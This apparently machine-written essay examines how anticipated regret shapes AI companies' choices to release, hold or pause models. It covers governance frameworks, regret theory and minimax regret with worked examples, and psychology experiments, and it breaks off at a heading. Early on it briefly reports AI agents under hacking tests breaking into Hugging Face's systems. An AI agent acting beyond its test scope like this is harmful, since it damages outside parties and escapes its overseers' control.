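# Anticipated Regret in AI Companies' Decisions to Release, Hold Back or Pause Models

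## The decision to release, hold or pause, and what regret means

Anticipated regret is the regret that decision-makers expect to feel if another option turns out to have been better, and that they consider before choosing. Someone who takes an umbrella when it might rain, because they would regret leaving it at home if they got soaked, is acting on anticipated regret.

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide several times in the life of each model whether to release, hold or pause it. Releasing a model means making it available outside the company, to everyone or to selected users. Holding means keeping a finished model back for a time or for good. Pausing means stopping or postponing training before the model is finished. A company risks a rival releasing first if it waits, and its own model doing damage if it goes ahead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI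 race*, from September 2026, describes the dilemma as "slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control".

### From training to general release

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The model first learns to predict text. Later, in reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as writing programs, and the score for each attempt is used to adjust the weights again. Staff test versions of the model during and after training, both for usefulness and for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computers or helping someone make a pathogen. The company then deploys the model internally, which means that its own staff and systems start to use it, often for coding and research. A limited release then gives access to selected outsiders, and a general release gives access to anyone who signs up. OpenAI's *Managing frontier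 AI risk*, published in November 2026, uses three broader stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

In practice the stages overlap, as they did with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) released in September 2026. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company nonetheless stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. On August 7 it concluded that Astra might have reached the level of hacking ability it calls Critical. Further tests settled the question. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that experts tested the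 model against a hardened browser, and Astra found unknown flaws and chained them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer.

OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it built stronger protections. It also introduced a check on the model's alignment (roughly, whether it keeps to its instructions and limits) that could block internal use. OpenAI put Astra into general release on September 3, with its *Safety overview* (2026), but at first only a small group of testers had access for advanced cybersecurity work.

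A company can regret a decision to train or test a model before deciding whether to release it, because training and testing can do damage outside the company. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, happened during testing.

### Who signs off, and what the company can undo

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, the chief executive or a designee decides whether to deploy a model and accepts any remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or designee appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The board of directors can reverse a decision. According to OpenAI (2025), the board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved. In August 2026 the company announced that it would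 revise the framework.

At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They judge whether the risk assessment is adequate and what development or deployment may follow. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the claim that other companies' models pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a role in Anthropic's governance, must also approve. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is less specific about who decides. It requires "the appropriate governance function" to find the remaining risk acceptable before an external deployment and, for some dangers, before a high-risk internal one as well.

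At two of the three companies, very few people make the final choice, and what they expect to regret could matter a good deal. But testers, engineers and the people who write risk reports have already determined which options reach these decision-makers and how dangerous each one looks.

How much a company may regret a decision also depends on whether it can reverse it. Most leading models run on the developer's own or rented computers, and users reach them over the internet. The company can restrict or withdraw such a model within hours. But once it publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and no one can recall the copies. Google points out that releasing weights may also let users remove the safeguards. Even with a hosted model, withdrawal only prevents further harm and can't undo earlier harm, such as the theft of a database. OpenAI includes a danger in the group it tracks most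 closely only if, among other conditions, the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

Holding and pausing look easier to reverse than releasing, but a company cannot recover the time it loses. It can release a held model the next week or restart training, as OpenAI did with its large training run on August 28. But if a rival released a model in the meantime, the company has lost the chance to be first.

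### Capability thresholds, safety cases and expected value

Companies have tried to settle part of these decisions before they face the pressure of a particular launch. They do this mainly by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's policy requires stronger safeguards. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry if it can meaningfully help a novice with basic technical training create a known biological or chemical threat.

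A company may still release a model that has crossed a threshold. At the High level, OpenAI requires sufficient safeguards before it deploys the model. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, which is why the finding about Astra affected training as well as the release date. OpenAI describes deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold as a holistic judgment on all the evidence. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. Google also acknowledges that its risk assessments involve some "subjective analysis". People's expectations of regret could influence these judgments.

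A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind (2025) called it "an assessable argument" that severe risks have been reduced to an acceptable level. For a model with strong hacking skills, developers might argue that the model refuses almost all requests for attacks, that monitoring catches most of the rest, and that only vetted defenders can use the unrestricted version, with test results supporting each claim. OpenAI's nearest equivalent is a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each, how well those safeguards work, and the remaining risk. A safety case applies only to its stated use, so an argument that holds for two hundred selected testers may fail for the general public.

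Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A hypothetical release with a 90% chance of a $1 billion gain and a 10% chance of $12 billion in damage has an expected value, in billions of dollars, of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 12 = −0.3, a loss of $300 million. If holding the model brings neither gain nor loss, a decision-maker who goes by expected value holds it.

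The companies' own rules come close to this. OpenAI considers both the scale and the probability of harm when it judges the remaining risk, but its governance framework rules out deployment if that risk exceeds an acceptable level, however large the benefit. Anthropic's approach is more like weighing benefits against risks, since its risk reports must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Neither approach mentions regret. To consider regret, a decision-maker asks how much better the rejected option would have done in each way the world might turn out. Regret theory, which economists proposed in 1982, formalizes this comparison and lets large differences count for more than their proportional share.

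### Regret and its neighbours

Experienced regret is what a person feels after the event, when they come to believe that another option would have been better. Anticipated regret is the expectation of that feeling beforehand. Only anticipated regret can influence the current decision, although past regret may sharpen what someone anticipates next time. Neither kind proves that the decision was bad, because a careful executive can take a sound gamble, lose, and still wish they had chosen otherwise.

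Other feelings and habits of judgment can push a release decision the same way as regret, and are easily mistaken for it. Suppose in March a company finishes a model that is very good at finding security flaws. Its chief executive can release it immediately or hold it until June while engineers strengthen the safeguards. She releases it, and in April criminals use it to shut down a hospital chain's computers.

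Investigators establish that the June safeguards would have stopped the attack. The chief executive concludes that the outcome would have been much better had she held the model. This is regret, which requires comparing what happened with what would have happened under a different choice.

The investigators might instead find that the criminals had another company's equally capable model ready and would have attacked the same hospitals on the same day. In that case, holding her company's model would have changed nothing. She may be bitterly disappointed, because April went far worse than she had hoped, but she had no better choice.

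Guilt can remain after that finding. Her company's model harmed the patients, and she may feel that she wronged them even though another tool was available. She could also feel regret without guilt. If she had held the model and a rival had released a similar one in May and taken her customers, she could have regretted the delay for years without having wronged anyone.

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, and whether an outcome counts as a loss or a gain depends on where a person starts. A loss-averse executive is more inclined to choose the March release if it would save a $50 million contract the company already has than if it would win a new contract of the same value. The difference between releasing and holding is $50 million in both cases, so the financial regret at stake is the same.

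Fear of blame depends on what other people can find out and whom they will hold responsible. If nobody could ever trace the attack to the model, that fear would disappear but the regret would remain. The two can also differ before the decision. When every competitor has already released something similar, few people will blame her for doing the same, however many hospitals are at risk. A favourable recommendation from an advisory group also protects her reputation without making the hospitals any safer.

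An executive probably feels several of these at once. An outsider who knows only that a company held a model for three months cannot tell which of them influenced the decision, or whether any did. An executive who felt none of them and only calculated the expected damages might have held the model for just as long.

### Two regrets, and whose they are

Two regrets matter most in these decisions. Regret at being beaten comes from having waited while a rival released first. Regret at causing harm comes from having released or trained a model that then did damage. In March the chief executive in the example can anticipate both, and they are reasons to choose different release dates. She does not know how close the rival is or how well the present safeguards will withstand deliberate attempts to break them, and both regrets depend on these facts.

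When an executive decides whether to release a model, it matters a great deal whose regret she considers. Her own might concern her reputation, shareholding or conscience, while the company's concerns customers, lawsuits and its market position. The public has the most at stake in a serious accident but no say in the release date. It can also lose from delay, for instance if hospitals wait longer for a tool that would have found their security flaws.

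In the invented example above, the release had a 10% chance of causing $12 billion in damage. Suppose the company would have to pay only $1 billion of that and strangers would bear the rest. The company's own expected value is then 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8, a gain of $800 million, whereas the full account showed a loss of $300 million. An executive who pictures only the company's bill also anticipates far less regret if things go wrong than one who pictures all the damage. Strong anticipated regret about causing harm therefore does not guarantee that an executive will be cautious on the public's behalf, because the harm they dread may be mainly harm to the firm.

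A company has no feelings, so its "regret" is shorthand for what its decision-makers expect to regret. Incentives and procedures pass these expectations on to everyone else in the company. For example, if a company rewards its managers for launches but never for preventing accidents, they will learn to dread a late release more than a harmful one, whatever their temperament.

Anthropic requires its risk reports to revisit certain decisions to deploy models internally and discuss whether they still appear reasonable in light of new information. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted reports. Knowing that colleagues will reread a decision gives people a reason to imagine beforehand how it will look. The requirement is therefore close to telling them to anticipate regret, but it may encourage fear of blame just as much. A procedure can also outlast the feeling that led to it. An executive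 who dreads a disaster may write a rule that delays a launch the following year, under a manager who doesn't share that worry and is only following the policy.

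## Regret theory and minimax regret, worked on a release decision

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, two of the economists who proposed regret theory in 1982, wanted to explain common choices between gambles that violate the standard theory, expected utility. (Expected utility works like expected value, except that it multiplies each probability by what the outcome is worth to the person instead of by a sum of money.) In regret theory, a person compares two options state by state, where a state is one way the world might turn out, such as "the model is safe and a rival ships within three months".

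### The rule

Call the options A and B. In a particular state A is worth a and B is worth b, so A is ahead by a − b, which is negative if A is behind. The person puts this gap through a function Q, multiplies the result by the state's probability p, and does the same for every other state. She prefers A to B when the total is positive:

Σ p · Q(a − b) > 0

Σ means "add up over all the states". Q has to satisfy Q(−x) = −Q(x), so that a gap of a given size counts as much when it favours B as when it favours A. Otherwise her preference could depend on which option she called A.

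Q combines the outcomes themselves with the feelings that follow them. Loomes and Sugden took a and b to be what each outcome would be worth to someone who simply received it, without having chosen it. A person who did choose A, and knows what B would have given her, ends up with a plus an adjustment R(a − b). The adjustment is negative if B would have been better, which is regret, and positive if A was better, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. Had she chosen B, she would have ended up with b + R(b − a). Subtracting one from the other gives A's advantage in that state:

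Q(a − b) = (a − b) + R(a − b) − R(b − a)

Suppose that being ahead by 10 gives her 1 unit of rejoicing and being behind by 10 gives her 3 units of regret. Then Q(10) = 10 + 1 + 3 = 14. If being ahead by 100 gives her 5 units of rejoicing and being behind by 100 gives her 60 units of regret, then Q(100) = 100 + 5 + 60 = 165, so a gap ten times as large counts nearly twelve times as much.

If Q is linear, so that Q(x) = x, the total is the expected value of A minus the expected value of B. Regret therefore changes decisions only when Q is curved. A person can feel a great deal of regret and still choose the option with the higher expected value, as long as the regret grows in proportion to the gap.

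Loomes and Sugden assumed that Q is convex for gains, meaning that it gets steeper as the gap grows. A large gap then counts for more than the smaller gaps that make it up, which is what regret aversion means. The examples below use Q(x) = x^1.5 for positive x. Q is 1,000 for a gap of 100 and about 354 for a gap of 50, so two gaps of 50 add up to only about 707.

David Bell independently reached much the same theory in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, also from 1982. He started from the idea that a sum of money does not fully describe an outcome, because the person may learn afterwards that another option would have paid more. Someone willing to give up some financial return to avoid that discovery will make several of the choices that had puzzled decision theorists.

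### Two release decisions

Suppose a company has finished a model and can release it now or wait three months while engineers test it further. The figures in both cases are invented and use arbitrary units of value. Each gap is the value of releasing now minus the value of waiting.

In Case 1, the model is probably safe, and releasing it early brings a modest advantage. But there is a 5% chance that the model has a flaw that leads to serious damage and that the extra testing would have caught.

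| Case 1: state | Probability | Gap | Contribution to expected value | Q(gap) | Contribution to regret sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, and a rival ships within three months | 0.50 | +10 | +5.0 | +31.6 | +15.8 |
| Safe, and no rival ships | 0.45 | +2 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +1.3 |
| Flawed, with damage that waiting would have prevented | 0.05 | −100 | −5.0 | −1,000 | −50.0 |
| Total | | | +0.9 | | −32.9 |

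An executive who goes by expected value prefers releasing the model by a narrow margin, while a regret-averse executive prefers waiting by a wide one. The accident and the benefit of beating the rival each contribute 5 to the expected-value column, so they cancel. In the regret sum, the accident counts about three times as much as that benefit because its gap is ten times as large.

In Case 2 the accident is twice as likely and somewhat less severe. The three months usually make no difference, but there is a 2% chance that a rival ships first and takes a market the company never wins back.

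| Case 2: state | Probability | Gap | Contribution to expected value | Q(gap) | Contribution to regret sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival ships first and keeps the market | 0.02 | +200 | +4.0 | +2,828 | +56.6 |
| The delay makes no difference | 0.88 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed, with damage that waiting would have prevented | 0.10 | −60 | −6.0 | −465 | −46.5 |
| Total | | | −2.0 | | +10.1 |

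Here the answers are reversed. Waiting has the higher expected value, but the regret-averse executive releases the model. The same executive, with the same Q, holds back a model with a 5% chance of causing an accident and releases one with a 10% chance.

Regret aversion therefore adds weight to whichever side has the larger gap between outcomes, so it doesn't always favour caution. It pushes an executive towards waiting if the worst outcome she can imagine is an accident, but towards release if it is losing the whole market to a rival, even when an accident is five times as likely as that loss.

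The regret-averse executive's choice still depends on the probabilities. In Case 1 this executive would release if the chance of an accident were below about 1.8%, whereas one who went by expected value would release if it were below about 5.8%. The choice also depends on the amount of curvature. Any exponent above about 1.07 reverses the expected-value answer in Case 1, but Case 2 needs one above about 1.34. The unit of value doesn't affect either answer, because with a power function, multiplying every gap by the same number leaves the sign of the total unchanged.

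An executive who counts only the company's own losses faces smaller gaps. If the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage in Case 1, the −100 becomes −10, the regret sum is about +15.5, and she releases the model.

The gap disappears when a rival's model would have done the same damage anyway, as in the earlier hospital attack example. If that were true of four-fifths of the accidents in Case 1, the remaining accidents would have a probability of 1%, and the regret sum would rise to about +7. The executive would then release the model, although the world would be as dangerous as before.

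### How regret-averse preferences can go round in a circle

The theory has an odd consequence when there are more than two options. Suppose a company has three launch plans and faces three equally likely states.

| Plan | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Each plan has an expected value of 2, so expected value gives no reason to prefer one over another. Compared with B, plan A is behind by 1 in two states and ahead by 2 in one. With Q(x) = x^1.5, the two small gaps count 1 each and the large one counts 2.8, so a regret-averse person prefers A to B. Compared with C, plan B is also behind by 1 in two states and ahead by 2 in one, so she prefers B to C. For the same reason, she prefers C to A. Her preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, the requirement that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefer A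 to C.

If the executives of this company compared the plans two at a time, the order would decide the result, because the plan left out of the first comparison would always win. If they started with A and B, they would choose A, and then choose C over A. If they started with B and C instead, they would choose B, and then choose A over B.

A person with cyclic preferences also looks easy to exploit. With these numbers, she would pay up to about 0.16 for each exchange of B for A, A for C, and C for B. A trader who charged 0.1 per exchange could return her to plan B with 0.3 less in every state, then start again. Loomes and Sugden, in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), answered this objection by extending the theory to choices among more than two actions. In the extended theory, a person with cyclic preferences between pairs does not keep trading in circles,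 and nobody can take her money this way. In the example, a person comparing all three plans together sees that each is best in one state, second in another and worst in the third, so she has no reason to pay for an exchange.

### Minimax regret

Regret theory requires probabilities, and a company may have no good estimate of the chance that its model enables a disaster. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) warns against "incredible certitude", making exact predictions from unsupported assumptions. An executive who shares that worry might prefer a rule that doesn't require probabilities.

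Minimax regret, which Leonard Savage discussed in 1951, is such a rule. The decision-maker first finds the best available outcome in each state. An option's regret in that state is how far its outcome falls short of the best one. She then chooses the option whose largest regret across all states is smallest.

In Case 1 the largest possible regret is 100 after releasing and 10 after waiting, so she waits. In Case 2 it is 60 after releasing and 200 after waiting, so she releases. The regret-averse executive made the same choices because, as the exponent in Q rises, the largest gap outweighs everything else in the sum. With two options, regret theory eventually gives the same answer as minimax regret. But the executive who uses minimax regret would wait in Case 1 even if the chance of an accident were one in a million.

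Planners use the rule for long-lived investments such as flood defences and energy networks, often under the name "least worst regret". Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, say the rule is popular because it concentrates on bad outcomes and because it gives public bodies a clear procedure without requiring them to defend a set of probabilities. If planners had probabilities, minimizing expected regret would be the same as minimizing expected cost.

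Minimax regret also avoids a fault in the simpler rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose that in one state a rival's model causes a catastrophe whatever the company does. Every option has its worst outcome in that state, so under the simpler rule the company would choose its release date by whatever trivial difference the date makes during the catastrophe. Minimax regret leaves out the part of the loss that no choice could have prevented. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on random problems with two equally likely scenarios and three options, with every cost drawn from between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.343 when choosing by worst cost and 0.329 when choosing by worst regret.

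The main weakness of minimax regret is that the choice can depend on options that nobody takes. Suppose releasing a model is worth 8 if the model is safe and 0 if it is dangerous, while waiting is worth 2 if the model is safe and 5 if it is dangerous.

| Option | Worth if safe | Worth if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 8 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
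| Wait | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Release has the smaller maximum regret, so the company releases the model. Now the company gets a third option, retraining the model with better safeguards. Retraining is worth 1 if the model was safe before retraining and 10 if it was dangerous.

| Option | Worth if safe | Worth if dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
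| Release | 8 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Retrain | 1 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The company now waits, even though it doesn't retrain the model and the outcomes of releasing and waiting are the same as before. The option to retrain improves the best available outcome if the model is dangerous, so the regret from releasing it in that case is now much larger.

Anderson and Zachary point out that people can exploit this. When a planner chooses among projects from several firms, a firm may be able to change the result by submitting a proposal it does not expect to win. The staff who prepare options for an AI company's chief executive could do the same. A manager could add an expensive retraining plan to the list to favor a delay, or leave it out to favor a launch.

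The list of states can be influenced in the same way. Someone can make waiting the minimax regret choice by adding one scenario in which a release does enormous damage, however unlikely that scenario is. Anderson and Zachary write that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may instead rely on a similarly arbitrary choice of a few scenarios.

Comparing only two options at a time would remove the influence of unchosen options, but it would also bring back the cycle. In the example with three launch plans, A's largest regret against B is 1 and B's largest regret against A is 2, so minimax regret favours A over B. It favours B over C and C over A in the same way.

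### What happened in the laboratory

Early experiments seemed to support regret theory. The experimenters kept the prizes and probabilities of two gambles the same and changed only which prizes fell in the same state. Under expected utility, this should not affect which gamble people choose. Under regret theory it can, because it changes the gap between the prize a person gets and the one they would have got from the other gamble.

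Suppose gamble A pays €24 with probability 40%, and gamble B pays €15 with probability 60%. If B pays whenever A does, A is ahead by €9 with probability 40% and behind by €15 with probability 20%. With Q(x) = x^1.5, the sum is 0.4 × 27.0 − 0.2 × 58.1 = −0.8, which slightly favours B. If A instead pays exactly when B doesn't, A is ahead by €24 with probability 40% and behind by €15 with probability 60%. The sum is then 0.4 × 117.6 − 0.6 × 58.1 = +12.2, so a regret-averse person switches to A.

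People may also switch because they give a prize more weight when they see it twice. In a table of the first arrangement, B's €15 appears in two columns, one for the 40% and one for the 20%, while in the second arrangement it appears in only one. Starmer and Sugden (1993), in *Testing for juxtaposition and event-splitting effects*, called this an event-splitting effect and tested for it separately from regret in an experiment. They concluded that the effects in earlier experiments were "largely due to" event-splitting. The result was awkward for regret theory, which Sugden had helped invent. Steven Humphrey's *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects?* (1995) confirmed the result, whether or not participants had complete information.

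The same objection applies to salience theory, a related idea in which people pay most attention to the states where the options differ strikingly. *A Comparison of Regret Theory and Salience Theory for Decisions under Risk* (2019) proves that the original regret theory is a special case of salience theory. *Salience or event splitting* notes that recent experiments on salience changed the number of states displayed as well as the gaps between the options. Event-splitting could also matter outside the laboratory. A risk report that lists theft, misuse by customers and sabotage on separate lines might alarm an executive more than one that gives their total probability on a single line, for reasons unrelated to regret.

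#### Measuring Q

Economists had used a convex Q to explain why people buy insurance with low deductibles and why investors hold on to losing shares, but nobody had measured Q in a way that avoided the event-splitting problem. In *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2010) did so with 55 students in Barcelona. Each student received €15, and six of them also played one of their choices for real money.

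The students first chose between pairs of gambles, such as a one-third chance of €20 and otherwise €16, or a one-third chance of a larger prize and otherwise €11. A computer adjusted the larger prize until the student was roughly indifferent between the two. That prize then replaced the €20, and the computer searched for the next one. Each increase had to make up for the same loss, getting €11 instead of €16, so each step up in the sequence of prizes had equal value to that student.

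The second part of the experiment balanced a single step against a longer gap. For example, one gamble might be ahead by one step with probability three-quarters and behind by a longer gap with probability one-quarter. If a student was indifferent between the two, the longer gap had to count three times as much as one step. That gap would be three steps long for a student with a linear Q, but only about 2.1 steps for one with Q(x) = x^1.5. The two gambles always paid different amounts in each event, so event-splitting could not produce the result.

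Bleichrodt and colleagues found that the students were disproportionately averse to large regrets, as the theory assumes. They measured each student's Q twice, with different prizes and probabilities, and got similar results.

An earlier experiment had more mixed results. In a working paper also titled *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007) tested 82 students in Rotterdam with larger amounts, mostly between €200 and about €1,200, and analysed the answers of 56. Q was convex for 30 of them, concave for 12 and mixed for 14. For most students, though, Q started out concave and became convex only for larger gaps. In the median data, a gap of two steps counted 1.53 times as much as a gap of one step, and the largest gap, five steps, counted 4.33 times as much. The five-step gap therefore counted slightly less than five times as much as the one-step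 gap, but more than two and a half times as much as the two-step gap.

The working paper suggests that people may not feel regret over small amounts. It also considers another explanation, that the students started from even odds and adjusted too little, which would have biased the measurements. One of three consistency checks also failed. The students' earlier answers implied that they should be indifferent between two gambles at a probability of about 0.60, but the median student was indifferent at 0.74.

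In this experiment a convex Q made students more willing to take risks. The riskier gamble had a less than even chance of paying more than the safer one, but the difference was larger when it did, so an aversion to large regrets was a reason to take it. The executive in Case 2 releases the model for the same reason.

#### Looking for the cycle

Convexity is only indirect evidence for regret theory. Its distinctive prediction is the preference cycle, which expected utility rules out, as does the best-known modern form of prospect theory. (In prospect theory people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and give small probabilities too much weight.)

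Two experiments in the 1990s found cycles in roughly 20% of cases, and the cycle that regret theory predicts was more common than its opposite. Starmer and Sugden tested several explanations for such cycles and concluded that anticipated regret was the best one, although small changes in how they displayed the choices affected the results. Humphrey replied that event-splitting best explained that sensitivity.

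Those experiments gave everyone the same gambles, which might have produced cycles only in people whose preferences happened to suit them. Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015) avoided this problem in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*. They measured the preferences of 54 students in Rotterdam, one at a time, and used each student's own sequence of prizes to build 14 sets of three gambles. Under regret theory, anyone with a convex Q should have made cyclical choices in every set.

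The measurements themselves seemed to support regret theory. The regret function was convex for 35 of the 50 students who remained after exclusions and concave for 15. The best-fitting exponent for the pooled answers was 1.67, and the students' individual exponents averaged 1.37. Cases 1 and 2 use an exponent of 1.5, which lies between these figures. With an exponent of 1.37, the regret-averse executive still waits in Case 1 but is almost indifferent in Case 2.

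Yet few students produced cycles. Between 6% and 20% did, depending on the set, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen at random. Averaged over the 14 sets, about 4% of the students showed the predicted cycle and about 6% the opposite one. When Baillon and colleagues simulated people who followed regret theory but sometimes made mistakes, at least a quarter of the simulated choices formed cycles, and about half did in the more realistic versions. Among the students whose regret function was clearly curved, those with more convex functions showed the predicted cycle somewhat more often, which was the one result that weakly supported the theory.

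A separate experiment, *Risky decision making*, looked for cyclic preferences, which a different theory predicts. Very few participants, if any, truly had them once the statistical model allowed for mistakes.

Baillon and colleagues found that prospect theory predicted their students' choices better than regret theory did. They suggest that regret theory leaves out how the outcomes within a single option affect one another, because it compares options only state by state. The curvature that they and others measured may therefore reflect something besides regret.

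An executive who overweighted small probabilities could make the same choices as the regret-averse one in both release decisions without feeling any regret. If she treated the 5% chance of an accident in Case 1 as 10%, the expected value of releasing would fall from +0.9 to −4.1, and she would wait. If she treated the 2% chance of losing the market in Case 2 as 4%, the expected value would rise from −2 to +2, and she would release.

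## What makes one possible regret weigh more than another

In regret theory, the weight of a possible regret depends on its probability and on the gap between the outcome of the chosen option and that of the rejected one. Psychologists have found that two people who miss out on the same amount can expect to feel very different amounts of regret, depending on how it happened. Their experiments tested individuals, mostly students, who read short invented stories or chose between small gambles. None studied an AI company, so applying the findings to decisions about releasing or holding back a model is reasoning by analogy.

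### Acting and failing to act

In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described two investors to participants in an experiment. Paul owns shares in company A, and during the past year he considered switching to company B but decided against it. George owned shares in company B and switched to company A. Each now learns that he would have been $1,200 better off with shares in B. A large majority of participants said that George, who acted, would feel more regret.

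Both men own the same shares and have missed the same sum. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people regret an outcome more when they can easily imagine it turning out differently, and that unusual events are easier to imagine away than normal ones. Leaving shares alone is normal, so people readily picture George doing it. Psychologists call the result the action effect, and many later experiments have reproduced it.

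Before they choose, people also tend to prefer harm from doing nothing over less harm from doing something, which is called omission bias. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked participants to imagine that their child had a 10 in 10,000 chance of dying in a flu epidemic. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children. Participants gave the highest vaccine death rate they would accept. Someone who only wanted the child to survive would accept any rate below 10 in 10,000, but most answers were well below 9.

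Participants were more reluctant to vaccinate when they heard that some children belonged to a group at special risk from the vaccine, even though no test could identify those children and the overall death rate was the same. Hearing that a group was at special risk from the flu made no difference.

Asch, Baron and colleagues, in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, looked for the same bias in real decisions about whooping cough vaccine. They sent surveys to 200 subscribers of a magazine that had published articles on both sides of the question and found the bias, though these readers are not typical parents. Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, disputed this whole line of research, asking in their subtitle where the "omission" and the "bias" were. Their question about omission is fair, because a parent who reads about a vaccine for weeks and then refuses it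 has arguably acted.

If releasing a model is like giving a vaccine that could itself cause harm, an executive will dread causing harm more than being beaten by a competitor, even when both outcomes fall equally short of what the other choice would have brought, and she will lean towards waiting. She may lean further if her staff report that the model could have a hidden flaw they can't test for, even if their overall risk estimate already includes that possibility.

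Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of the action effect, the tendency to regret an action more than a failure to act that turns out equally badly, depends on what is normal. In a company that ships a new model every few months, releasing is normal. The launch date is set and customers expect it, while holding the model back requires a meeting, a decision and an explanation to investors. If the company did hold it back and a rival took those customers, people in the company could easily imagine having kept to the schedule, so the action effect would add to their regret at being beaten.

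#### Regret in the long run

The action effect also seems to weaken with time. In *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret*, Gilovich and Medvec (1994) asked people about the regrets of characters in two scenarios and about their own regrets from two periods. Actions caused more pain in the short term, but people regretted inaction more in the long run. Kahneman suggested, and Gilovich and Medvec later agreed, that these were two kinds of regret, a "hot" kind felt immediately after a bad outcome and a milder, wistful kind about what might have been.

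Siu Kit Yeung and Gilad Feldman repeated four of the five studies in 2022. According to Silicon Canals, a news site, their sample was 988 Americans, while the original's best-known figure, an 84-to-16 split, came from only 32 people. Three of the four studies supported the pattern, with weaker effects. The study in which people recalled their own regrets, the closest of the four to real life, did not. Richardson and Gilovich (2023), in *A very public replication of the temporal pattern to people's regrets*, maintain that people looking back on their lives mention things they failed to do significantly more often than things they did.

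In studies of regret, people tend to regret their actions more in the short term and their failures to act more in the long term. An executive who imagines the month after a launch may therefore dread an accident most, while one who imagines her retirement may dread having held back a model that would have made the company successful. But probably few participants in these studies were looking back on an action that injured strangers, and there is little reason to think that regret over such an action would fade in the same way.

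#### When the last decision went badly

A company deciding whether to release a model usually has earlier outcomes to look back on, and these can reverse the action effect. In *The Inaction Effect in the Psychology of Regret*, Zeelenberg, van den Bos and colleagues (2002) told students about two football coaches whose teams had both lost their previous match 4–0. One coach then fielded three new players, the other kept the same team, and both lost 3–0. Other students read that both teams had won the previous match 4–0, or read nothing about it.

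Across three experiments with 390 students, 91% thought that a coach who changed a winning team would feel more regret than one who left it alone. With no information about the earlier match, 78% expected more regret from the coach who made changes. After an earlier defeat, only 31% did, and the rest expected more regret from the coach who had done nothing. A bad result gives people a reason to act, so inaction becomes the unusual choice, and the coach who made changes can at least tell himself that he tried.

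Suppose a company held its last model for three months of extra testing and lost customers to a rival. If it holds the next model too and loses again, its executives will ask themselves why they didn't change their approach. Regret at being beaten therefore weighs more for a company that is already behind. Regret at causing harm weighs more for a company whose last release did harm, because if it kept to its usual schedule and caused a second accident, its executives would ask themselves why they hadn't held the model this time.

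The reversal weakens when the earlier loss gives little guidance about what to change. In a further experiment with 100 students, 38 of the 50 who read that the earlier defeat was against other amateurs expected more regret from the coach who did nothing. Among the 50 who read that it was against a top professional side, 27 did. By the same reasoning, a company that did extra testing and lost to a rival with ten times its computing power has learned little about whether the testing was a mistake.

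Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester, in *How decision failures shape escalation of commitment* (2026), ran two experiments with a total of 302 innovation managers, who are closer to executives than students judging imaginary coaches are. They compared how managers handled a failing project after either dropping a promising one too soon or persisting with a bad one. Having dropped a good project made managers expect more regret over dropping the next, and those strongly motivated by possible gains were then more inclined to continue with it. Having persisted with a bad project made managers expect more regret over continuing, and those less concerned with avoiding losses were then more willing to stop.

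Because the second project was failing too, regret over one mistake made some of these managers more likely to make the opposite mistake. Temperament can also matter. *At Least I Tried*, a study of how people judge decisions that turn out badly, found that people who focus on gains attribute less regret to action than people who focus on avoiding losses, while the two groups attribute similar regret to inaction. Two chief executives with the same history and the same risk report could therefore weigh the two regrets differently.

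### What the decision-maker expects to find out

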